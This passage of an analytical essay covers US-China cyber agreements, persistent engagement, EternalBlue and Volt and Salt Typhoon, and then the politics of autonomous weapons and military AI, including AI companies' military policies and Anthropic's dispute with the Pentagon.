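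Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may never have meant to stop and only wanted to avoid getting caught, or that it may have seen little reason to keep the promise once the United States restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. The trade war cannot explain thefts in 2015 and 2016, but it could explain why the problem grew in 2018. Burke adds that Xi may have regarded the promise as a personal one to Obama, and that Chinese officials may have counted the theft of technology with military uses as ordinary spying. Trump's officials made that position easier to argue by describing economic security as part of national security.

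### Checking without inspectors

Outsiders could partly judge whether China was complying with the agreement, even though nobody inspected Chinese army buildings. A hacker has to enter the victim's network and may leave evidence there, whereas a secret germ weapons factory stands on the violator's own territory. To identify attackers, investigators compare their tools, servers, working hours and the language settings in their code with those from earlier break-ins. Private companies can do much of this and publish the results, so the American government could accuse China without revealing its own intelligence sources.

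The method has gaps that better hackers can exploit. Mandiant found that in 2012 attackers typically spent 243 days inside a network before anyone noticed. A public accusation could take much longer. In 2014, prosecutors described a theft from the aluminium company Alcoa in 2008. Even when investigators learn who took a file, they may not learn who used it. Whether a theft broke the 2015 promise depended on its purpose, which even inspectors in China would have had trouble proving.

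### The UN's voluntary norms

In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, governments should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should not, in breach of international law, intentionally damage infrastructure that provides essential services to the public. Nor should they attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should also help other countries whose infrastructure comes under attack.

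The UN experts' norms did not ban spying or commercial theft. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) suggests that the United States left commercial theft out because it expected China and Russia to block a ban. Two months after the experts agreed on the norms, Xi accepted such a ban in Washington under threat of sanctions. No comparable threat backed the UN norms, and the experts created no body to investigate violations or decide who was responsible.

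On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later blamed officers of Russian military intelligence.

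## Cyber operations since 2016

By 2018 many officials in Washington believed that sanctions, criminal charges and expulsions had failed to stop foreign hackers. The US military adopted a strategy called persistent engagement, which means working against rivals' hackers continuously rather than responding only to serious attacks. Much of this work takes place abroad, sometimes inside rivals' own networks, and the military calls that part "defend forward".

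### The change of policy in 2018

U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, explained the new approach in a "vision" published in the spring of 2018. Its planners thought that Russia, China and others had learned to keep their operations below the level of an armed attack. Each theft or leak was too small to justify military retaliation, but together they weakened the United States. Cyber Command proposed to interfere with the hackers every day, which would compel them "to shift resources to defense and reduce attacks".

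This is the reciprocity argument with an unusual prediction added, that rivals will keep hacking until somebody obstructs them and will then do less of it. The planners gave little thought to the possibility that rivals would do more. They listed only two risks, that the work would overstretch scarce specialists and that other countries would accuse the United States of militarising cyberspace. An early critic in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, accepted their account of the problem but warned about operations in the networks of friendly countries, which hackers often use to reach their targets.

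The rules for approving operations changed too. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, political scientists writing in 2019 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research centre, say that President Barack Obama's secret directive of October 2012 required several agencies to review each offensive operation. The agencies had to ask whether other means would work better and whether the operation might expose American spying. In August 2018 President Donald Trump replaced the directive with one that let the military act with far less consultation. That month Congress also declared that secret military cyber operations were a "traditional military activity". The declaration freed them from the presidential approval that covert action had needed since 1974, although the Pentagon still had to report to Congress.

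Trump also reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to hack, including permission to steal and publish Iranian and Russian documents, a kind of operation Obama's White House had rejected in 2016.

The best-known early operation took place on 6 November 2018, the day of the midterm elections. Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as American voters in 2016. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, called the operation a success but found no evidence that it had deterred Moscow from further cyberattacks.

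Russia also tried to influence the 2020 election. American intelligence agencies did not see the persistent attempts to enter voting systems that they had seen in 2016, perhaps partly because of Cyber Command or better defences. In the same year Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter at least nine American government agencies. Cyber Command had been practising persistent engagement for more than two years when a private company, FireEye, discovered the break-in.

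### Two predictions

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, whose ideas helped to shape the strategy, argued that it would not lead to uncontrolled escalation. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018) starts from an idea of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that two enemies in a limited war can come to recognise which moves are within the rules without negotiating. In the view of Fischerkeller and Harknett, rivals in cyberspace have already reached such an "agreed competition", whose upper limit is effects as serious as an armed attack.

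They give two main reasons for staying below that limit. A destructive cyberwar would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. It would also entitle the victim to respond with bombs and missiles in self-defence. They therefore expect states to break into more systems, in more countries, without causing more physical damage, and they expect the limits to become clearer as rivals encounter each other more often.

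Fischerkeller and Harknett say that agreed competition would break down if one side kept losing ground until its power declined relative to its rival's. That side might then turn to destructive attacks. By this reasoning, American passivity is dangerous, but American success is also dangerous because it could make Russia or China the declining side. They concede that a state with a lasting advantage has reason to show restraint.

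They also warned that adversaries might respond to the new strategy with alarming but minor attacks to frighten the United States into dropping it, and that this should not weaken American resolve. They may be right, but the warning makes their prediction hard to disprove, since a rise in attacks would not count against it.

Robert Jervis, who described the security dilemma in 1978, and Jason Healey, a veteran of the military's first joint cyber command, take a gloomier view in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They accept, however, that cyber operations can relieve pressure in ordinary times. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and let the military disrupt Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence.

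They worry much more about a severe crisis. A government that expects war and plans to exploit a security hole may attack early, for fear that its enemy is about to close the hole. The victim of an intrusion may also be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or about to attack.

Healey and Jervis also think that hacking is growing because each side reacts to the others. The central American cyber force had 25 people in 1998, more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018, and dozens of countries have created similar forces. Since nobody else seems to hold back, restraint looks like "a sucker bet". Healey and Jervis object that American officials who argue this way forget that "the United States was a predator long before it was prey". For example, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program came before Iran's attacks on American banks.

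Both pairs of researchers expect ordinary hacking to stay short of war, so the absence of a war does not show which pair is right. They differ over whether persistent engagement will reduce intrusions and over what will happen in a crisis.

### What the data and experiments show

Valeriano and Ryan Maness, later joined by Jensen, have compiled a list of publicly known cyber operations between rival states. The version that Valeriano and Jensen analysed for the Cato Institute has 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Rivals that responded usually matched the severity of the original operation or stayed below it.

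The data also make American policy before 2018 look less passive than its critics suggested. Of the other 35 operations that drew a response, 25 were Russian or Chinese ones that the United States answered, often by watching the intruders and then disrupting them. So Washington was already retaliating, but more selectively.

The figures also offer little support for the new strategy's other promise, that offence makes rivals stop. Only 11 of the 272 operations, four per cent, won even a temporary political concession, and each of those also involved other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. Valeriano and Jensen conclude that attacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks. Cyber Command could reply that it aimed to wear hackers down, which requires no concession.

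All 272 operations took place before persistent engagement began. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announced a second version of the data in 2022, but that version ends in 2020. Neither version includes secret responses. Healey and Jervis worry that years of intrusions will lead a government to build a larger force and take bigger risks, which a count of direct replies doesn't capture. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) also argues that researchers rarely measure escalation with transparent, reproducible rules.

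Experiments can test situations that have not happened. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, to read about an attack on the country's infrastructure. They varied the means of attack and the damage separately, so that some people read about the same number of deaths from different weapons. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, this is how many supported airstrikes in return, as they reported on the political science site Good Authority:

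| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42 per cent |
| Conventional attack | 55 per cent |
| Nuclear attack | 62 per cent |

The 13-point gap between a cyberattack and a conventional one suggests that people treat the two differently. But 42 per cent is a lot of support for bombing another country, and nobody has yet had to react to a real cyberattack that killed thousands. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans favoured retaliation in kind but became willing to go further as deaths and economic damage increased. Healey and Jervis conclude from Kreps and Schneider's result that a rival has less reason to hold back from a cyberattack if it believes Americans will not take one very seriously.

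War games offer similar evidence. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described games in which players acting for Beijing mostly preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. The researchers then presented a crisis to 800 survey respondents. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose more escalatory options.

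*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a larger set of games that added nuclear weapons. The 580 players handled a crisis in which some teams had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Confidence in their hacking tool encouraged players to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. This made it more dangerous than fear of being hacked, which did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. Some teams that knew they were vulnerable gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated it, which raises the risk of an accident.

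There is little real experience to compare with these games. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nuclear-armed equals have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and that research gives no grounds for confidence that such operations would be safe. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a partial test. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before the invasion began on 24 February 2022, and operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The timing fits the expectation that states will use such attacks early in a war. But Moscow had already decided to invade, and NATO did not treat the damage in Germany as an armed attack.

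### Why intrusion grows without leading to war

Most intrusions kill nobody and do damage that engineers can repair. The victim may not notice for months and may then need more time to identify the attacker, by which point a military response would look like a new attack. Both governments can also keep an incident quiet, as Washington and Moscow did with the Soviet pilots in Korea. Spies who get into a valuable network usually want to keep their access, which they would lose by wrecking it.

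Intruders also have reason to keep breaking in, because they risk little when detection takes years and leads to only a few sanctions. Fischerkeller and Harknett have therefore been largely right so far that competition would stay below the level of armed attack. The evidence is much weaker for Cyber Command's belief that constant American pressure would make rivals do less.

### EternalBlue and the cost of keeping a flaw secret

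To get into a rival's network, a hacker often needs a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Telling the maker protects everyone who installs the fix, including the rival. Keeping the flaw secret preserves a way into the rival's computers but leaves one's own hospitals and companies exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The NSA kept one such flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. The flaw was in the system Windows computers use to share files. The NSA's tool for exploiting it, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over a machine even if its user made no mistake. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue.

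Many organisations had not installed the patch. On 12 May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked users' files and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. EternalBlue accounts for only part of that damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords to reach machines that already had Microsoft's patch. North Korea and Russia were responsible for the attacks, but the NSA had built EternalBlue and then lost control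 of it.

A rival can also learn from an attack on its own systems. Symantec found that a Chinese group had been using versions of the NSA's tools since March 2016, five months before the leaks began. The company's analysts thought the group might have copied the tools after observing an American operation.

American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide which security flaws to disclose. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies concerned. They have five working days to accept or dispute the agency's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they disagree, they discuss it, and then a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

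The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and how valuable it is to spies, police and soldiers. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government should normally tell the maker within seven working days. The board must review any flaw it keeps secret each year. The rules allow exceptions, for example where a contract with the seller or an agreement with a foreign partner forbids disclosure.

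Estimates of how often others find the same flaw vary widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret flaws in 2017 and put the rate at 5.7 per cent a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using a different collection, put it at 15 to 20 per cent. If the yearly rate stays constant at r, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within five years is

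1 − (1 − r)^5.

That gives a probability of about 25 per cent at the RAND rate, and between 56 and 67 per cent at the higher ones. There is thus a real possibility that a rival "already has" the flaw, but this is also a reason to repair it, since keeping it would leave one's own side exposed to a known danger. The calculation leaves out theft, which is how others obtained EternalBlue.

The public cannot judge whether the board strikes a sensible balance. The NSA has said it historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review, but a few serious flaws could matter more than all the others. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, ten of which it had previously kept, but it did not say how many it still held. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours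 of learning of them, and outside researchers have found that its spy agency has access to the reports.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group it linked to China. The group had entered power, water, transport and communications networks in the United States, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The intruders mostly used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, which made them hard to tell from ordinary staff. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. Many of its targets had little value for spying, so the agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

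Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage operation that became public in the autumn of 2024, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers collected records of who had called whom and listened to some calls by senior politicians. They also got into the systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, which helped them spy. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries.

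| | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Telecommunications companies | Power, water, transport and communications |
| Likely purpose | Spying | Disruption in a crisis or war |
| Closest American parallel | NSA spying on Huawei and foreign phone networks | Reported intrusions into Russia's power grid |

Washington is in a weak position to call Salt Typhoon illegitimate, since its own agencies do the same kind of work. Volt Typhoon is more threatening, but the United States has reportedly prepared similar attacks. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's electricity grid, both as a warning and to prepare for a conflict. Trump denied the story. If it was true, both governments' claims about hostile intruders may be accurate, and each may regard its own intrusions as a deterrent.

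China denies that it runs Volt Typhoon. In 2024 its national virus response centre published three reports calling the group an American invention. This claim is not believable, because many governments and companies have traced the intrusions independently. According to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the American delegates understood this as an indirect admission.

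Beijing's accusations about American hacking are more plausible. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees wanted for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 hacking tools against the centre in Xi'an that keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said an attack there could have disrupted communications, finance and power supplies, much the same charge Washington makes about Volt Typhoon. The NSA has hacked Chinese targets before, but the ministry published too little evidence for outsiders to confirm this case.

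Nobody can say whether persistent engagement encouraged Volt Typhoon. Some of its intrusions began in 2019 or earlier, around the time American policy changed, but China would want to slow American forces in a war over Taiwan whatever Cyber Command did. American pressure has not ended the intrusions. The FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked home and office routers in December 2023, and within months researchers saw the group rebuilding its network.

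The voluntary norms governments accepted in 2015 are of limited help because they discourage damage to essential services, which Volt Typhoon is not known to have caused. A promise to stay out of water and power systems altogether would be clearer. Victims could partly check compliance by searching their own networks, but a search can miss intruders.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has favoured more offensive operations, though its treatment of particular rivals has varied. In early 2025 American news outlets reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told Cyber Command to stop planning operations against Russia during peace talks over Ukraine. The Pentagon denied it. That summer Congress approved $1 billion for offensive cyber operations to support American forces in the Pacific. But in December the Financial Times reported that the administration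 had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to protect a truce in the trade war.

In January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said American "expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights, and the top US general said Cyber Command had taken part in the operation. If hackers did cut the power, the United States carried out the kind of attack it accuses China of preparing.

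On 12 August 2026 Trump ordered a programme that brings private companies into offensive operations. Vetted American companies may act against foreign criminal groups under government direction, but not against hackers working for a state (Stanciuc 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the programme in September, arguing that companies can help the government deter cybercrime (Geller 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, sees the programme as a signal to adversaries that the United States is hardening its position, but thinks much depends on the risk companies will accept.

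Criminals who demand ransoms from hospitals are a better target for this policy than foreign governments. They want money, so disrupting their servers reduces what they can earn, and American companies often know those servers well. But the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw in Russia, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*. An American company could attack what it takes for a gang and hit people working for Russian intelligence. Moscow would then have to decide whether the company had made a mistake or the American government had ordered the attack. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and mistaken identity.

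## Autonomous weapons and the military use of AI

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. Navies have used such weapons for decades, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. AI now makes it possible to build cheap drones that find and attack vehicles and people by themselves. American officials have argued that Russia and China will build such drones whatever the United States does, and some AI companies gave similar reasons when they dropped their limits on military work.

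### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by how their targets are selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself and control when it fires. The operator can select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

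| What the operator does | Type of weapon | Special approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one tank, and the drone homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Switches on a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and can stop it | Autonomous, supervised | No |

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 wording on human judgment without making it clearer.

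Three senior officials must approve a weapon of the second kind before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it can't. They also need a legal review and plans to test the weapon against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these requirements "in cases of urgent military need", but Congress must be told of any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

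The directive does not cover cyber weapons, and it probably does not cover software that only suggests targets to a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to hitting it as a weapon. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the 2023 version is still the latest public text. A bill in Congress would write parts of that version into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgement would involve either.

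### What rivals have built and used

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, used the "they soon will" form of the reciprocity argument when he said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were already selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes on their own. In 2021 a national commission on AI, with Work as vice-chair, advised against a worldwide ban, partly because it expected that Russia and China would not keep their promises.

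By the directive's definition, China has had an autonomous weapon since the 1990s, when it bought the Harpy from Israel. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. But the US Navy had fielded something similar in the 1980s, a Tomahawk missile that could search the sea for Soviet ships. The claim that adversaries already have autonomous weapons matters more for weapons that hunt vehicles or soldiers, which are much harder than radars to distinguish from their civilian counterparts.

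In April 2018 Chinese diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off and that killed indiscriminately, which hardly any army would want. This position leaves China free to build almost any autonomous weapon. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, noticed that the Chinese air force announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the same day that the diplomats called for the ban. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how it would use these weapons.

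The evidence about Russia comes from the battlefield. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, used AI to find and select targets by itself and contained a processor made by the American company Nvidia. Ukraine is an interested party, but it had wreckage to examine. A drone's components can show that it is able to select targets, but not how often it does so without a person involved.

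Ukraine also wants more autonomous drones. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres, so Ukrainian companies make modules that keep the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These drones are semi-autonomous by the American definition, but Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, said, "We strive for full autonomy," as quoted in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread.

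A drone that needs no radio link is useful against jamming even if every enemy drone still has a pilot. Each army would therefore want such drones whatever the other did, which supports the prediction that a rival at war will not hold back.

The United States has not held back either. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said they would overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass". She was responding to China's numbers of ships, missiles and people, so the plan would have made sense even if China had no autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target in an internal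 memo is for it to start work by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Rivals are indeed building these weapons, and Russia has probably used some, but the claim that they accept no limits is unproven. Neither country has published rules as detailed as the American ones, but even a military with no ethical concerns would want drones that don't attack its own troops.

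### How the argument changes public opinion

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, tested the argument on Americans. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments with a convenience sample, which was easy to recruit but did not represent the whole population. Some respondents answered a plain question about autonomous weapons. Others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them.

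Among people asked about autonomous weapons without added context, 48 per cent opposed them, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support for developing them was significantly higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Horowitz later said in a lecture, covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries already have the technology.

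In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that the added context favoured the weapons and never mentioned malfunctions or civilian deaths. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that her own survey had shown that most people start out opposed, so he wanted to know what could change their minds. He added that he had told some respondents the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Carpenter is right that Horowitz's experiment doesn't measure people's considered moral views, but it does measure how people respond when a politician makes the reciprocity argument and nobody answers it.

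Later surveys found the same shift. In a 2018 poll cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found 48 per cent opposed to AI weapons and 39 per cent in favour, almost the same as Horowitz's figures nine years earlier. Opinions again changed when the question said another country was working on such weapons.

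*AI on the Battlefield?*, the most informative test, surveyed 2,500 Americans. Support rose when respondents learned that rivals were developing the weapons, but also when they learned that allies were, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation. People may also take other countries' interest as a sign that a weapon is useful or normal. Competition from other countries did not change support for international limits, so voters who accept "they already do it" as a reason to build may still want a treaty.

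Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more, and the researchers suggest that some of these people consider military AI a strategic necessity.

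### Google, OpenAI and Meta

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". In June 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It kept the right to do other military work, such as cybersecurity.

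The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, above all Palantir. Google's withdrawal therefore did little to limit American military AI. But Google was able to withdraw without much harm to the country, which weakens the claim that an American company must do such work to keep up with China.

Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". They named no rival country and gave no example of harm the pledge had done in nearly seven years.

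OpenAI had changed its rules a year earlier, in January 2024, when it dropped its outright ban on "military and warfare" uses. The new policy still forbade using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but a spokesperson said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as securing open-source software. This was not a reciprocity argument. That December, however, OpenAI agreed to work on defences against drones with the weapons company Anduril, which referred in its announcement to an "accelerating race between the United States and China".

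Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were "racing to develop their own open source models". Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from an older version of Llama. Meta said the researchers had no permission.

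That gave Meta the best factual case of the three companies. Its ban had not stopped the Chinese researchers, while American agencies that respected the licence had to do without Llama. But the researchers had Llama only because Meta had published it, so Meta had helped create the competition it cited.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to work with the military, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But it ruled out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

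In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, published Hegseth's strategy for "Military AI Dominance". He wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and in late February he gave Anthropic a few days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He wrote that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also wrote that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government can legally buy.

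Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that existing law and policy covered both. They objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do, possibly during a crisis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also told CBS News that the military had to be ready for "what China is doing".

Amodei did not dispute the point about China. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help make them more reliable. The reciprocity argument is a poor answer to his objection about reliability, because American weapons would be no more reliable if an enemy had them too. It does not answer the objection to surveillance at all, because the Chinese government's monitoring of its own citizens gives the Pentagon no military reason to monitor Americans. The complaint about a private veto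 is stronger, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives.

The two sides also meant different things by "autonomous". Amodei meant weapons that take people out of the decision entirely, whereas the directive includes weapons that an operator can still stop. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the lack of an agreed meaning has become a serious gap in policy.

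On 27 February Trump told government agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in that strike. If a person did approve it, neither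 Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons nor the directive's special reviews would have applied.

Anthropic sued under two laws and has had opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

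Trump has since extended the pressure to other suppliers. His June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A company that wants to limit military uses of its AI may now lose more than one contract.

### The Geneva talks and the problem of inspection

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. They meet under a convention on conventional weapons that has 128 members, and any member can block a decision. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. About 100 countries wanted binding rules.

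Russia objected through an all-night session. On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" a set of rules by 2028 but left open whether these would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules but does not mention China.

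American officials can fairly say that Russia will not accept a treaty. But the United States does not want one either, so nobody has tested whether Russia would still refuse if it were the only major power opposing one.

Even willing governments would find such a treaty hard to check. Chemical weapons inspectors can count and seal shells, but an inspector who examined a drone might find the same camera, processor and explosive whether or not a person had to choose the target. The American directive covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and it requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. This rule is sensible because it lets them correct dangerous behaviour, but it also means that a drone could run different software within hours of passing an inspection. Governments would also be reluctant to show inspectors the software, because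 an enemy who studied it could learn how to fool the weapon.

Even evidence collected after an attack may not show whether a weapon chose its own targets. In 2021 UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but they did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes defining AI weapons by how they behave. This is clearer than defining them by their parts, but outsiders can test a weapon's behaviour only if its owner lets them.

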